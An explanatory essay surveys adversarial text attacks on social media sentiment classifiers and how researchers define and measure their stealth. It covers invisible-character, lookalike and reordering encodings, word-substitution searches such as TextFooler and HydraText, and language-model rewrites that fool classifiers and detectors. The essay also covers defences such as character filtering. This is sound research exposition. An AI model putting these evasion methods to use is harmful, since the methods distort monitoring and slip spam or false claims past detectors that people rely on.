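# How stealthy adversarial text attacks on social media sentiment analysis are, and how stealth is measured

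## Sentiment classifiers, altered posts and who might notice them

Sentiment analysis uses software, called a sentiment classifier, to judge whether a piece of writing expresses a positive, negative or neutral attitude. Companies, researchers and investors run classifiers on far more social media posts than any staff could read. An adversarial text is one that somebody has deliberately altered so that a classifier that classified the original correctly now gets it wrong. The alteration, whether to a letter, a word or a whole sentence, is called a perturbation.

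Stealth is how likely a perturbation is to go unnoticed by a particular observer. Researchers disagree about what it requires. Some want the altered post to look the same on the screen, and others want it to read naturally. A third group argues that an attacker often doesn't need to hide the change from people and only has to get past the classifier. Knowing how a classifier processes a post makes the disagreement easier to follow, because the classifier works on something rather different from what a reader sees.

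### From post to label

A worked example in Hugging Face's *Behind the pipeline*, a lesson from a company that distributes language models, takes the sentence "I hate this so much!" through a small sentiment classifier. A tokenizer first splits the sentence into tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks) and looks up an integer for each. "Hate" becomes 5223 and the exclamation mark becomes 999. With a marker at either end, the sentence is now a row of eight integers. The model turns each integer into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers, and adjusts the vectors in the light of the words around them. A final layer reduces all this to one raw score per label: 4.1692 for negative and −3.3464 for positive. To get probabilities, the program raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, a step known as softmax:

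P(negative) = e^4.1692 / (e^4.1692 + e^−3.3464) ≈ 0.9995

Positive gets the remaining 0.0005, and the program reports "negative".

Classifiers for tweets usually have a third label, neutral, but otherwise work the same way. For *TweetEval* (2020), a benchmark for tweet classification, researchers retrained the language model RoBERTa on 60 million tweets. A successor was trained on about 124 million, and *ChatGPT in education* (2023) used it to sort tweets about chatbots in schools. One tweet in that study scored 0.536 for neutral, 0.370 for positive and 0.094 for negative; another scored 0.826 for negative. The program picks the label with the highest score, however narrow the lead, so the first tweet looks much easier to push to a different label than the second.

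Large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, can now do this job on instruction, but they have not displaced small classifiers. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026), small models trained for the task matched or beat prompted language models on a standard test of positive against negative sentences, at roughly a hundredth of the cost. In *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews* (2026), which tested the harder task of naming emotions in app reviews, Gemini-3.5-Flash and GPT-5.2 clearly beat every small classifier. But Gemini took 1.21 seconds per sentence, while the small classifiers took 1 to 3.5 milliseconds. At those speeds, processing a million sentences one at a time would take Gemini two weeks and the small classifiers less than an hour.

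The two kinds of system also often fail on different texts. In *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (2026), a small classifier and three large language models shared only about 24% of their errors on product reviews. Those reviews were unaltered, so we can't infer from this figure whether an altered post that fools one system would also fool the other. The difference is still a reason to check which classifier was fooled in any reported attack.

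### What people do with the labels

The most familiar use of sentiment classifiers is brand monitoring. Brand24 advertises a tool that automatically scores mentions across platforms and sends an alert when the tone shifts. A U.S. Chamber of Commerce article describes tools that also try to detect sarcasm. Researchers use sentiment labels to track opinion over time. For example, the *Tweet Insights* (2023) platform plots the average monthly sentiment of tweets containing a given phrase.

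Investors and economists look for market signals in social media sentiment. The Federal Reserve paper *More than words* (2023) presents an index of financial sentiment on Twitter whose overnight level helps predict the next day's stock returns. Results elsewhere are more mixed. *LLM-Based vs. Lexicon-Based Sentiment Signals for Tail-Risk Detection in Meme Stocks* (2026) reports that a simple word-list method, applied to posts from the Reddit forum r/WallStreetBets, explained almost nothing about returns. A richer index built with a language model did better for one stock, AMC. The paper recommends treating such scores as a complement to other evidence.

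In most of these uses, a single post has little effect. *Tweet Insights* averages the scores of up to 1,024 tweets per phrase per month and requires at least ten. If each score runs from 0 to 1, one altered tweet can move an average of 1,024 tweets by less than 0.001, but an average of ten by as much as 0.1. An attacker would therefore have to alter many posts to shift the score of a much-discussed brand or share, and a perturbation that nobody notices in one post may form a visible pattern when repeated in five hundred.

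### What counts as an adversarial text

The most useful formal definition comes from Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. Let F be the classifier and x an original text that F labels correctly. An attack is a search for an altered text, x_adv, that meets two conditions:

- G(F, x_adv) is true, where G stands for the attacker's goal;
- C₁(x, x_adv), …, Cₙ(x, x_adv) are all true, where each C is a constraint that the change must satisfy.

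An attack can aim for any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular wrong label (a targeted attack). *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) notes that the two are equivalent when there are only two labels. With three labels they differ, because an attacker who wants a complaint classified as praise fails if it is classified as neutral, but an untargeted count would score that as a success.

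An attack's stealth comes from its constraints, which the definition leaves open. Morris and colleagues sort the possible constraints into four linguistic kinds. An attack need not impose all of them, but it needs at least one. Otherwise, an attacker could "fool" the classifier by deleting the word "not", which would change the sentence's sentiment and make the new label correct. At a minimum, people would still have to give the altered text its original label.

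The paper's example is a film review: "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." A version of the language model BERT, trained on reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes, labelled it negative, but changed the label to positive when "film" became "films". (The paper's caption gives the opposite direction, but the labels printed beside the sentences and the plain meaning of the review both support negative to positive.) Here F is the BERT classifier, and G is true because the label is no longer negative. The constraints included a grammar checker and minimum scores for similarity in meaning. The extra letter doesn't stop a person from understanding the review. The classifier, though, doesn't process letters directly. A tokenizer that lists both words gives them separate integers, so the model must learn from its training data to treat them much the same.

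This definition is narrower than some. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) count as adversarial any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, including one written from scratch. That is sensible for security in general, but most measures of stealth need an original to compare with the attacker's text.

### Levels of change and what the attacker knows

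Surveys such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) sort perturbations by the size of the unit they change. Character-level attacks add, drop or swap characters within a word. Word-level attacks replace words, typically with near-synonyms. Sentence-level attacks add, delete or paraphrase whole sentences, and some attacks mix the levels.

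*Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) includes two altered versions of one film review. In the first, a character-level attack has removed a letter from the opening word, which anyone might take for a typo. In the second, a word-level attack has changed "american teen comedies" to "usa childish comedies", which looks clearly odd. The level alone does not determine how odd a text looks, though, because a word-level attack also produced "films", which differs from the original word by one letter.

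How hard it is to find a perturbation depends on what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's internals and can calculate which tokens the label depends on most. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and study the output. If the output includes confidence scores, the attacker can tell whether each change helped, for example by seeing the negative score fall from 0.83 to 0.60. If it includes only the label, the attacker can't tell whether a change helped until the label flips.

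Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that security research should concentrate on this last case, because a real content filter only lets a message through or rejects it. *LBA* (2026) also deals with attackers who see only decisions and can submit few texts. Someone attacking a sentiment classifier may not see even the decision, because a monitoring tool reports to its customer and the person who wrote the post normally never learns its score. Such an attacker would have to prepare the text on another model and hope that it also works on the target. *SEP-Attack* (2026) takes this approach, and its targets included language models acting as classifiers.

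### Who is looking, and what they can compare

The study of adversarial examples began with images, and so did its idea of stealth. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a guide to an open-source library of text attacks, includes a photograph of a pig that an image classifier labelled an airliner after someone had added a little carefully chosen noise. The original and altered photographs look identical to a person because a pixel's brightness can shift by an amount too small to see. Letters cannot be changed by degrees, so any edit replaces one symbol with another, and someone comparing the two versions can usually find it. The main exception is a change to the underlying characters that leaves the displayed text looking the same.

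A side-by-side comparison is therefore a fair test of an altered image but, as Tonni and colleagues observe, unworkable for most altered text. People on social media also rarely see both versions. Somebody scrolling past the review with "films" in it has never seen the version with "film", but they can notice if something reads strangely. Gilmer and colleagues separate these cases by what the attacker must achieve. An *indistinguishable* change has to survive comparison with the original, whereas a *non-suspicious* input only has to pass as genuine. They also describe *content-preserving* changes, which may be obvious as long as the content survives. Their example is an illegal stream of a boxing match, cropped or re-filmed to get past a copyright detector, whose viewers can see the tampering but don't mind because they want to watch the match.

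So a claim that an attack is stealthy is incomplete until it names an observer. Three matter for social media posts.

The *reader* sees a post once, in passing, and can compare it only with how people normally write in that setting. Morris and colleagues note that a sentence that looks innocent in a young child's homework could look suspicious in an academic paper. By the same reasoning, a missing letter should attract less attention in a tweet than in a press release.

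A *human moderator*, who checks posts against a platform's rules, reads more purposefully and may have more evidence, such as the account's other posts or a batch of near-copies that users have reported. These could well include the original text.

An *automated filter* is a program that screens posts, either on the platform or just before they reach the sentiment classifier. It works on the stored characters, not their appearance, so it can detect changes that people can't see. It can also check a post against a dictionary or millions of other posts. Zhang and colleagues warn that spelling and grammar checks may catch or correct a perturbation before the classifier receives it. However, a filter can miss a change that a person would find odd, such as "usa childish comedies", because every word in the phrase is in the dictionary.

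### A sentiment score does not decide whether a post stays up

Fooling a sentiment classifier usually doesn't get a post past the platform's defences, because the classifier measures opinion, not whether a post breaks the rules. A furious complaint about an airline is negative but breaks no rule, and a cheerful post can be spam. *Involvement drives complexity of language in online debates* (2025) uses separate models for sentiment and offensive language on the same tweets, because the two judgements are different. Alsmadi and colleagues likewise list sentiment analysis separately from the detection of hate speech, spam and misinformation.

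Chen and colleagues object to sentiment analysis as a test of security because it is not a security task. That seems too strong where money depends on the score, as it may with a trading signal. They have a point about moderation, because a high success rate against a classifier of film reviews is weak evidence that an attacker could get banned material past a filter. Someone spreading abuse needs the filter to let the post through, whereas someone trying to distort a brand's score may be posting material that no filter would have stopped. The risk for the second attacker is then that a reader or the monitoring firm notices the odd wording.

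The separation does not hold when a detector relies on tone. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) describes a false news story that a detector accepted as real after a language model rewrote it in a positive tone. The rewrite did change the story's sentiment, though, so a sentiment classifier would have been right to label the new version positive.

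## The view that a stealthy change is one the eye cannot see

An attacker can change the characters stored for a post without changing how it looks on screen. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) argue that only this kind of change is truly imperceptible. Every earlier text attack they reviewed made changes a reader could see. Misspellings look out of place, they write, and paraphrases often sound odd or noticeably change the meaning.

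They did not test that judgement on readers, but the argument in favour of their view doesn't depend on it. If the altered post looks exactly like the original, people will read the same sentiment in it, and there is no question of whether a near-synonym kept the tone. The attacker can also make as many changes as it takes to fool the classifier, because fifty invisible characters are no easier to see than one, while word replacements tend to make a post odder as they accumulate. In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, the altered post is indistinguishable from the original.

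### A definition based on the display

Boucher and colleagues call a change to a text's encoding imperceptible if it meets either of two conditions:

- display software that complies with the text standard shows no visual change at all; or
- the display does change, but too subtly for the average reader to notice in common fonts.

A program can check the first condition. The second is a claim about people, so a proper test would need readers, but Boucher and colleagues suggest two machine substitutes. One is to require that a computer vision model cannot tell pictures of the two displayed texts apart. The other is to cap the difference at any single pixel. If R(x) is the picture of text x and p is a pixel, the cap can be written as

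max over p of |R(x)_p − R(x_adv)_p| ≤ ε

where ε is the tolerance. This is close to the way image researchers limit noise in a photograph, but it suits text less well. Most text is dark on a light background, so one stray dot can produce almost the largest possible difference at its pixel even though nobody would notice it. A small ε therefore comes close to demanding identical pictures, which is the first condition again.

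Boucher and colleagues judged visibility by how text looked in one widely distributed font, and took their lookalikes from an official list of characters that are meant to share a shape. They also had a vision model group the font's characters by appearance, and its groupings were similar to those in the official list.

### Why the screen and the classifier diverge

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode, the standard behind almost all text on the web, had assigned numbers to 143,859 characters when Boucher and colleagues wrote their paper. A font supplies the shape of each character, and it can give two characters with different numbers the same shape.

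Some of this duplication is harmless. An accented letter such as "é" can be stored as one character or as two, a plain letter followed by an accent. Unicode treats the two versions as equivalent and defines procedures, called normalization forms, for converting between them. *Data interference* (2025), a paper on errors in linguists' text collections, distinguishes such equivalents from homoglyphs, or lookalikes, which look the same or nearly the same but count as different characters. Normalization generally leaves lookalikes from different alphabets unchanged because Unicode classifies them as different letters.

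A tokenizer works from the stored characters. If one letter of "hate" in the earlier example were replaced with a lookalike, the word would look the same on screen, but the tokenizer's lookup would fail or return a different integer. Depending on the tokenizer, the model might receive a generic "unknown" token, several fragments, or a rare token it has learned very little about.

Boucher and colleagues divide the possible changes into four families:

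- *Invisible characters* take up no space on the screen but can split a word in two for the tokenizer.
- *Lookalikes* replace a character with another of the same or nearly the same shape.
- *Reorderings* misuse the controls that let right-to-left scripts such as Arabic share a line with English. The stored order then differs from the displayed order.
- *Deletions* add a character together with a control that erases it from the display. The erased character stays in the stored text, and the classifier still processes it.

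### The experiments of 2021

Boucher and colleagues attacked five open models, including a translation system from Facebook, a toxicity classifier from IBM and a sentiment model distributed by Hugging Face. They also attacked three commercial services: Microsoft's translator, Google's translator and Google's toxicity scorer, Perspective. For each text, an automated search tried many variants with up to five changes and kept those that moved the output furthest. The search could query the model without limit but had no access to its internals.

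The sentiment model was a small relative of BERT that sorts text into six emotions. The search tried to push each of 500 test sentences towards each of the six labels. With five changes, up to 79.2% of these attempts succeeded, depending on the family. One of the six targets is always the label the model already gives, so a sixth of the attempts would succeed with no change. If those always succeeded, the rate for the other five labels was about 75%, which is still very high for a targeted attack.

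Invisible characters had no effect on this model. The other three families did more damage with each additional change, a pattern that held across the systems tested. Boucher and colleagues conclude that one change can seriously impair vulnerable models and that three can break most of them. In a translation example, they scored the French version of one short sentence against a reference translation, with 100 as a perfect match. One invisible character cut the score from 100 to 19.3, three cut it to 1.9, and five cut it to 0.9.

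Two further results suggest that attackers lose little by keeping their changes invisible. On a Facebook model that judges whether one sentence contradicts another, ten imperceptible changes worked about as well as five established attacks that make visible edits. Hiding the model's confidence scores also made almost no difference. With five changes, targeted attacks succeeded 80.0% of the time when the attacker saw the scores and 79.6% when the attacker saw only the label. But even the attacker without scores saw the label after every attempt, which someone posting about a brand normally would not.

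Pajola and Conti (2021), in *Fall of Giants*, used a cruder method that needs no access to the target. They took 1,094 hateful tweets, found the negative words with VADER, a free word-list sentiment tool, and inserted invisible characters into them. They sent the altered tweets to four commercial sentiment services. The table gives the median negativity score, where 1 is extremely negative.

| Service | Original tweets | One invisible character per negative word | Several per negative word |
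|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Google Cloud Natural Language | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| IBM Watson | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Microsoft Text Analytics | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

These are shifts in a score, not counts of changed labels. Pajola and Conti acknowledge that their method can only weaken the negativity. It cannot steer a tweet towards a label the attacker chooses. Still, a firm that averages such scores would have recorded much less hostility than its customers were reading.

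Invisible characters misled three of these services but had no effect on Amazon's or on the sentiment model that Boucher and colleagues tested, probably because the systems treat unfamiliar characters differently. Pajola and Conti trained their own classifiers on 1.6 million tweets and varied only a few details of this kind. One network, which read whole words, mislabelled 7% of negative tweets as positive before the attack and 38% after a single insertion per negative word. Another read letter by letter and discarded any character outside its vocabulary, so the altered tweet and the original became the same input, and its error rate stayed below 6%. An attack on the encoding may therefore succeed or fail because of a preprocessing choice unrelated to how well the model classifies sentiment.

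### Newer tokenizers and language models

All those systems are at least five years old, and current tokenizers seldom lose an unusual character altogether. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to mark documents with invisible characters so that their owners can tell if somebody trained a model on them. It reports that ten representative tokenizers, including those of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, reliably recognised the marks. The characters therefore reach the model as extra tokens.

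Extra tokens can themselves do harm by pushing part of a text past a model's length limit. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) tested programs that detect machine-written text. Invisible characters pushed 99.4% of the texts past the detector's limit of 512 tokens, compared with 5.2% of the clean texts, and the detector did not process anything past that limit. This is less likely to happen with tweets because they are short, but a long review or forum post could lose its ending, where people often give their verdict.

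Large language models can often understand text despite invisible characters. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted one after every visible character in a set of school mathematics problems, a far heavier alteration than five changes per text. DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 88.5%, and a mid-sized Qwen3 model's fell from 95.6% to 57.5%. Llama models did very poorly. With three invisible characters after each visible one, DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved 70.6% of the problems, but the Qwen3 model solved only 2.2%. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same family, partly because large models can read words spelled out one letter at a time. A bigger Qwen3 model lost less than three percentage points when it received otherwise unaltered problems spelled out this way.

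A model that can still extract the numbers from a corrupted mathematics problem can probably tell an angry post from a happy one, though Zhuo and colleagues did not test this. But a sentiment label can depend on a single word. Moffett and Dhingra, in *Close or Cloze?*, find current language models surprisingly robust to several kinds of altered spelling, but note that it is unclear when a model recovers the altered word and when it relies on the context. Context helps if the rest of the post expresses the same sentiment, but much less if only the altered word does.

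*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular language models often recognise a lookalike character and substitute the ordinary one, but miss some that people read easily.

The small classifiers still used for much routine sentiment work seem to have gained less. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) attacked a detector of machine-written text built on RoBERTa, the model behind the tweet classifiers described earlier. The detector caught every unaltered text. When lookalikes replaced 5% of the characters, about 15 per text, it missed 13% of the texts, and when they replaced 20%, it missed 41%. Replacing more than 20% made no further difference. The weakness lies in the tokenizer and the model's knowledge of rare tokens, so a sentiment classifier built on RoBERTa would share it, even though its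 task is different.

### Invisible to people, conspicuous to a program

The main objection to this view is that it considers only human readers. A program can find an invisible character in a single pass through the text, and ordinary English prose rarely needs one. Pajola and Conti make the same point about their own attack. When they removed the inserted characters, VADER's scores returned to the original distribution. They also suggest running a classifier on both the raw and the cleaned text and looking for discrepancies, which would reveal the attack as well as undo it.

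A change that readers cannot see can therefore be easier for an automated filter to catch than one they would notice. Odd wording such as "usa childish comedies" may pass the filter, while a lookalike letter from another alphabet in the middle of an English word is hard to explain as innocent.

Filtering unusual characters is somewhat harder on social media, where some of them have legitimate uses. Some emoji consist of several characters joined by an invisible one, and people who mix Arabic or Hebrew with English may need the direction controls. Flagging every unusual character would raise many false alarms, so a filter has to check where the character occurs. That is more work than a blanket ban, but far easier than deciding whether an odd choice of word was deliberate.

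Defenders of the view can reply that a filter only matters if somebody has installed it. In 2021, Boucher and colleagues found that a Google search for a common phrase returned about 990 million results, while the same phrase padded with invisible characters returned none. They reported their findings to the companies concerned, but Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, writes that "virtually no changes" had followed more than two years later. The exception was Google Translate, which now resisted lookalikes and invisible characters but not reorderings. Boucher's explanations include the cost of retraining large models and the tendency of security and language-technology staff to expect each other to fix the problem.

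More recent evidence supports this. Li and colleagues found that their invisible marks survived six standard pipelines for cleaning training data, and that the public interfaces of ChatGPT, Le Chat and DeepSeek did not filter them out. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested messaging apps, anti-spam services and open models with both visible and imperceptible changes, and every system was vulnerable to altered spam.

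The reply is correct about many real systems, but it means this kind of stealth depends on operators neglecting to check characters. An operator who adds a character check can remove much of that stealth at once, including from posts already in the archive.

### Fonts, apps and delivery

Even for human readers, whether a change is visible depends on how the text is displayed. A font may show a normally invisible character as a visible symbol. If the font has no shape for a rare character, most software displays a placeholder such as an empty box, which is more conspicuous than a typo. Lookalikes also vary in how closely they match the original. The paper on computer science problems shows several stand-ins for the digit 7, one of which looks quite different from it. Reorderings don't depend on the font, but applications sometimes handle the characters that control text direction differently.

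The altered characters also have to survive being copied, sent and displayed. Boucher and colleagues note that most systems do not copy deleted text to the clipboard, so an attacker usually has to send a deletion attack straight to the model. Boucher adds that some PDF viewers remove invisible characters before displaying a page. Salman and colleagues included only changes that they had confirmed would survive delivery as real text messages. Li and colleagues recovered their marks intact from four websites, including Wikipedia and GitHub.

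The 2021 sentiment experiments by Boucher and colleagues and by Pajola and Conti skipped this step and submitted altered texts directly to the classifiers. Their results show how those classifiers handled the texts, but an attacker on a social network would also need the platform to store the characters unchanged, the monitoring firm to collect them unchanged, and each reader's app to keep them hidden.

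## The view that a stealthy change is one that reads naturally

In most work on word-level attacks, researchers accept that people can see the altered words. They want the post to give no cause for suspicion to a reader who never saw the original. In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, the text must be non-suspicious but need not be indistinguishable from the original.

This standard suits social media, where readers rarely see two versions of a post, and a change that meets it leaves no strange characters for a filter to find. But whether a post reads naturally depends on readers' judgment, which a program can only estimate.

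### Four constraints

Morris and colleagues illustrate each of their four kinds of constraint with a version of Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that breaks it:

- *Semantics*: the meaning must stay the same. "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" fails.
- *Grammaticality*: the change must not add grammatical errors. "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" fails.
- *Overlap*: the two texts must share most of their characters. "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" fails.
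- *Non-suspicion*: the text must appear unmodified. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning and the grammar, but it puts "thee" beside a word first recorded in 1806.

A common measure of overlap is edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into the other. Even a small edit can change the meaning of a sentence or break its grammar. Replacing four letters turns "winter" into "summer", and deleting one turns "compares" into "compare". Overlap also matters mainly to an observer who has both versions, so on this view it is the least important of the four.

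Non-suspicion is the constraint that expresses the view directly. To test it, Morris and colleagues propose showing judges a shuffled mix of genuine and altered texts and asking which ones a computer has changed. An altered text passes if

(judges who call it computer-altered) / (all judges) ≤ ε

where the researcher chooses the limit ε. Many papers settle for less. *Breaking BERT* (2025), which attacks a classifier of tweets, asks that people give the altered tweet the same label, that its meaning stay similar and that its language be fluent. The "gonna" line could arguably meet all three requirements and still make a reader of Shakespeare stop.

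### How a word-substitution attack works

Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, state the task for sentiment analysis in three conditions. F is again the classifier, H is the label a person would give, and Sim is a semantic similarity score, a language model's estimate of how close two texts are in meaning:

F(x_adv) ≠ F(x)
H(x_adv) = H(x)
Sim(x_adv, x) ≥ ε

The attack usually begins by estimating how much the classifier relies on each word. It hides the word and measures how far the probability of the correct label, y, falls. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models*, write this as

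importance of w = P(y | x) − P(y | x with w hidden)

Suppose a classifier gives a review a negative score of 0.93, and the score drops to 0.58 when "dull" is hidden. The importance of "dull" is then 0.35. Starting with the most important word, the program proposes replacements, discards any that fail the constraints and keeps one that lowers the score. It repeats this for each word until the label flips or it runs out of words. Some attacks, including the one by Enhos and colleagues, then restore any original word whose replacement was unnecessary.

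The condition about H causes most of the difficulty because a search may try thousands of candidates, too many for a person to judge each one. The program therefore uses substitutes for human judgment, such as the similarity score, a rule that nouns can only be replaced with nouns, or a grammar checker.

Errors in these stand-ins can make an attack look stealthier than it is. In *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, Morris (2020) replaced words with their opposites to test whether similarity models would detect the change. In one film review, "please those who love movies" became "displease those who hate movies", and a widely used model still scored the two versions at 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. When a text like this passes the filter and the classifier changes its label, the fault may lie with the filter. Morris found these failures less than half as often as ordinary successful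 attacks, so they don't account for all the successes reported in the literature. But an attack that tries many candidates and keeps any that pass the filter has many chances to find such a failure.

### Where the replacement words come from

TextFooler, an attack from 2019, replaces words with their near neighbours in a set of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that researchers have adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart. It then checks each replacement's part of speech and how similar the whole text is to the original.

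A word has the same neighbours in every sentence, so the typical error is a synonym for the wrong sense of the word. Morris and colleagues found that TextFooler had turned "Great character interaction" into "Gargantuan character interaction", and a "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". Few people would write either phrase, though a thesaurus could lead to both.

BAE and BERT-Attack instead get candidate replacements from BERT, a language model trained to predict missing words. These replacements tend to fit the sentence better, but a word that fits may mean the opposite of the original. Wang and colleagues show a review in which BAE changed "this silly film" to "this wonderful film". In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a study of attacks on automated peer review, BERT-Attack changed "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery".

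A reader who has not seen the original has no reason to suspect either phrase. But if a classifier rates the review as more positive after "silly" is changed to "wonderful", the new rating may be correct, so a text can read naturally and still fail as an adversarial text.

A review can keep its overall sentiment even when one word in it is reversed. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) compared four attack programs with 43 people who tried to fool the same sentiment classifier by changing single words in film reviews. Other readers rated the results for sentiment and naturalness on five-point scales. In one review TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", and the classifier switched to positive. The readers still rated the review's sentiment 1.0, the most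 negative score possible, and its naturalness 4.0. Presumably the rest of the review made the opinion clear. A tweet has much less text that could do this.

The same study shows that a grammar checker's error counts do not always match readers' ratings of naturalness. The checker counted an average of 10.8 errors in the original reviews, 11.7 after TextFooler and 15.0 after BAE. But among altered reviews that fooled the classifier and kept their sentiment, naturalness ratings fell by only 0.20 points after BAE and by 0.67 after TextFooler, a difference that could be due to chance. One BAE version replaced "dullest" with "liest", which is not a word, and readers rated it 3.7, compared with 4.5 for the original.

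Naturalness fell as the share of replaced words rose, though the correlation was modest (r = −0.31). More surprisingly, the human attackers were no better at preserving naturalness than most of the programs, and their successful reviews lost 0.50 points. Mozes and colleagues suggest that limiting attackers to single-word swaps may be unrealistic even for people, and that researchers should consider changes to whole phrases.

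Names are a persistent problem. *Q-FAKER* (2025) shows BERT-Attack turning the name "frevert" into "frucg". Wang and colleagues tried to prevent such errors by having a large language model propose synonyms and leaving names and pronouns alone. Their two human judges thought a computer had altered 13% of the resulting texts, a far smaller share than for TextFooler or BAE. But the attack flipped the predicted sentiment of only 25.5% of short film reviews, while TextFooler flipped 89.8% with its original constraints and 31.4% with stricter ones. Morris and colleagues had seen a similarly sharp drop in success when they tightened TextFooler's constraints in 2020.

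Newer attacks still have this problem. Every method compared in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) replaced proper nouns and abbreviations. In a post about a brand, that could defeat the attacker's purpose, because followers would notice the wrong name and a monitoring tool that searches for the correct name might never collect the post.

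### HydraText and stealth as a goal of the search

When a constraint is used as a filter, a text that barely clears the threshold is as acceptable as one that clears it easily, so the search does not favor the better one. In *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) illustrate the result with four film reviews. As an ordinary search pushed each review closer to the wrong label, the number of replaced words rose quickly and the similarity score fell.

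Their attack, HydraText, makes stealth part of what the search tries to achieve. When the attacker can see confidence scores, it rates each candidate on three goals:

- f₁ is 1 if the label has flipped, and otherwise 1 minus the probability of the correct label;
- f₂ is the number of replaced words with a minus sign in front, so fewer replacements score higher;
- f₃ is the semantic similarity score.

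One candidate beats another if it is at least as good on f₁ and f₂ and better on one of them. If they tie on both, the one with the better f₃ wins. Because f₁ is capped at 1, making the classifier more confident in the wrong label doesn't improve the score. Once a text fools the classifier, the search can improve it only by changing fewer words or staying closer to the original meaning.

HydraText flipped BERT's classification of every long film review while replacing an average of 3.7% of the words, compared with 5.8% for TextFooler. In one sentence, it changed "a solid performance" to "a dependable performance", which reads more naturally than a rival attack's "a sturdy discharging".

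Liu and colleagues also asked people to judge the altered texts, because fewer changes and a higher similarity score do not prove that a text reads naturally. Five volunteers, all film fans, rated 400 altered film-review sentences from 1 (machine-generated) to 5 (human-written), where 3 means "not sure" and 4 means "more like human-written". HydraText averaged 3.59, and the two rival attacks averaged 3.18 and 2.96.

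A reader might not put much weight on these ratings. The published table has no margin of error and no score for unaltered sentences, so we can't tell whether 3.59 is close to what genuine reviews would get. With only five judges, one person's taste matters a good deal. If a single judge had rated HydraText's sentences two points higher than the others did, that alone would account for almost all of its lead over the nearest rival.

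The number of sentences in each average is also unclear. The judges found that 77.78% of HydraText's sentences kept their original sentiment, compared with 66.67% and 62.96% for the rivals. These figures cannot come from 400 sentences per attack, because two thirds of 400 is not a whole number. All three match whole numbers out of 27 (21, 18 and 17), which suggests that the number per attack was a multiple of 27. If it was 27, HydraText's lead of 11 percentage points over the closer rival is only three sentences. The panel's ratings are some evidence that HydraText reads better than two older attacks on film reviews, but they can't establish that people in general would take the results for genuine.

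Later attacks have built more of the constraints into the search. *LBA* combines similarity and the share of changed words with the number of grammatical errors and perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. These are still automatic estimates, and an attack that optimises them may improve its scores more than it improves the writing.

### Rewriting by language models

An attacker can also paraphrase the whole post. Morris and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that a perfect paraphrase would preserve meaning and grammar and arouse no suspicion, losing only its overlap with the original text. They expected such attacks to become more practical as paraphrasing models improved.

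Results with large language models largely support this, though the recent evidence is mostly from tasks other than sentiment analysis. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) tested fact-checking systems built on language models. Rewrites fooled the systems in 20% to 40% of cases, compared with at most 3.9% for older attacks on words and characters. The comparison somewhat favours rewriting, because the older attacks need confidence scores and their texts had to be prepared on a substitute model. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) found an even larger gap when GPT-4o classified spam, abuse and false claims. Tailored rewrites succeeded in 47% to 97% of cases, depending on the task, while an earlier method based on generic edits succeeded in about 1% at most.

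Paraphrases typically go wrong by losing content. Sultana and colleagues inspected one set of apparently successful spam rewrites and found that many were much shorter than the originals and kept only fragments of them. An automatic similarity check had still given these texts high scores. In a sentiment attack, the equivalent would be a complaint rewritten to be politer and vaguer. It might read well, but it would be less of a complaint, and a classifier that labelled it neutral might be right.

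*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful test of meaning, a preregistered experiment. People and the language model Llama 3.3 rewrote personal stories to fool a classifier that separates true accounts from invented ones. Both had to write naturally and keep the meaning, the grammar and roughly the length. A separate group of 349 people judged whether each version followed realistically from a short summary of the story. The model's versions did as well as the originals, while the human versions did worse.

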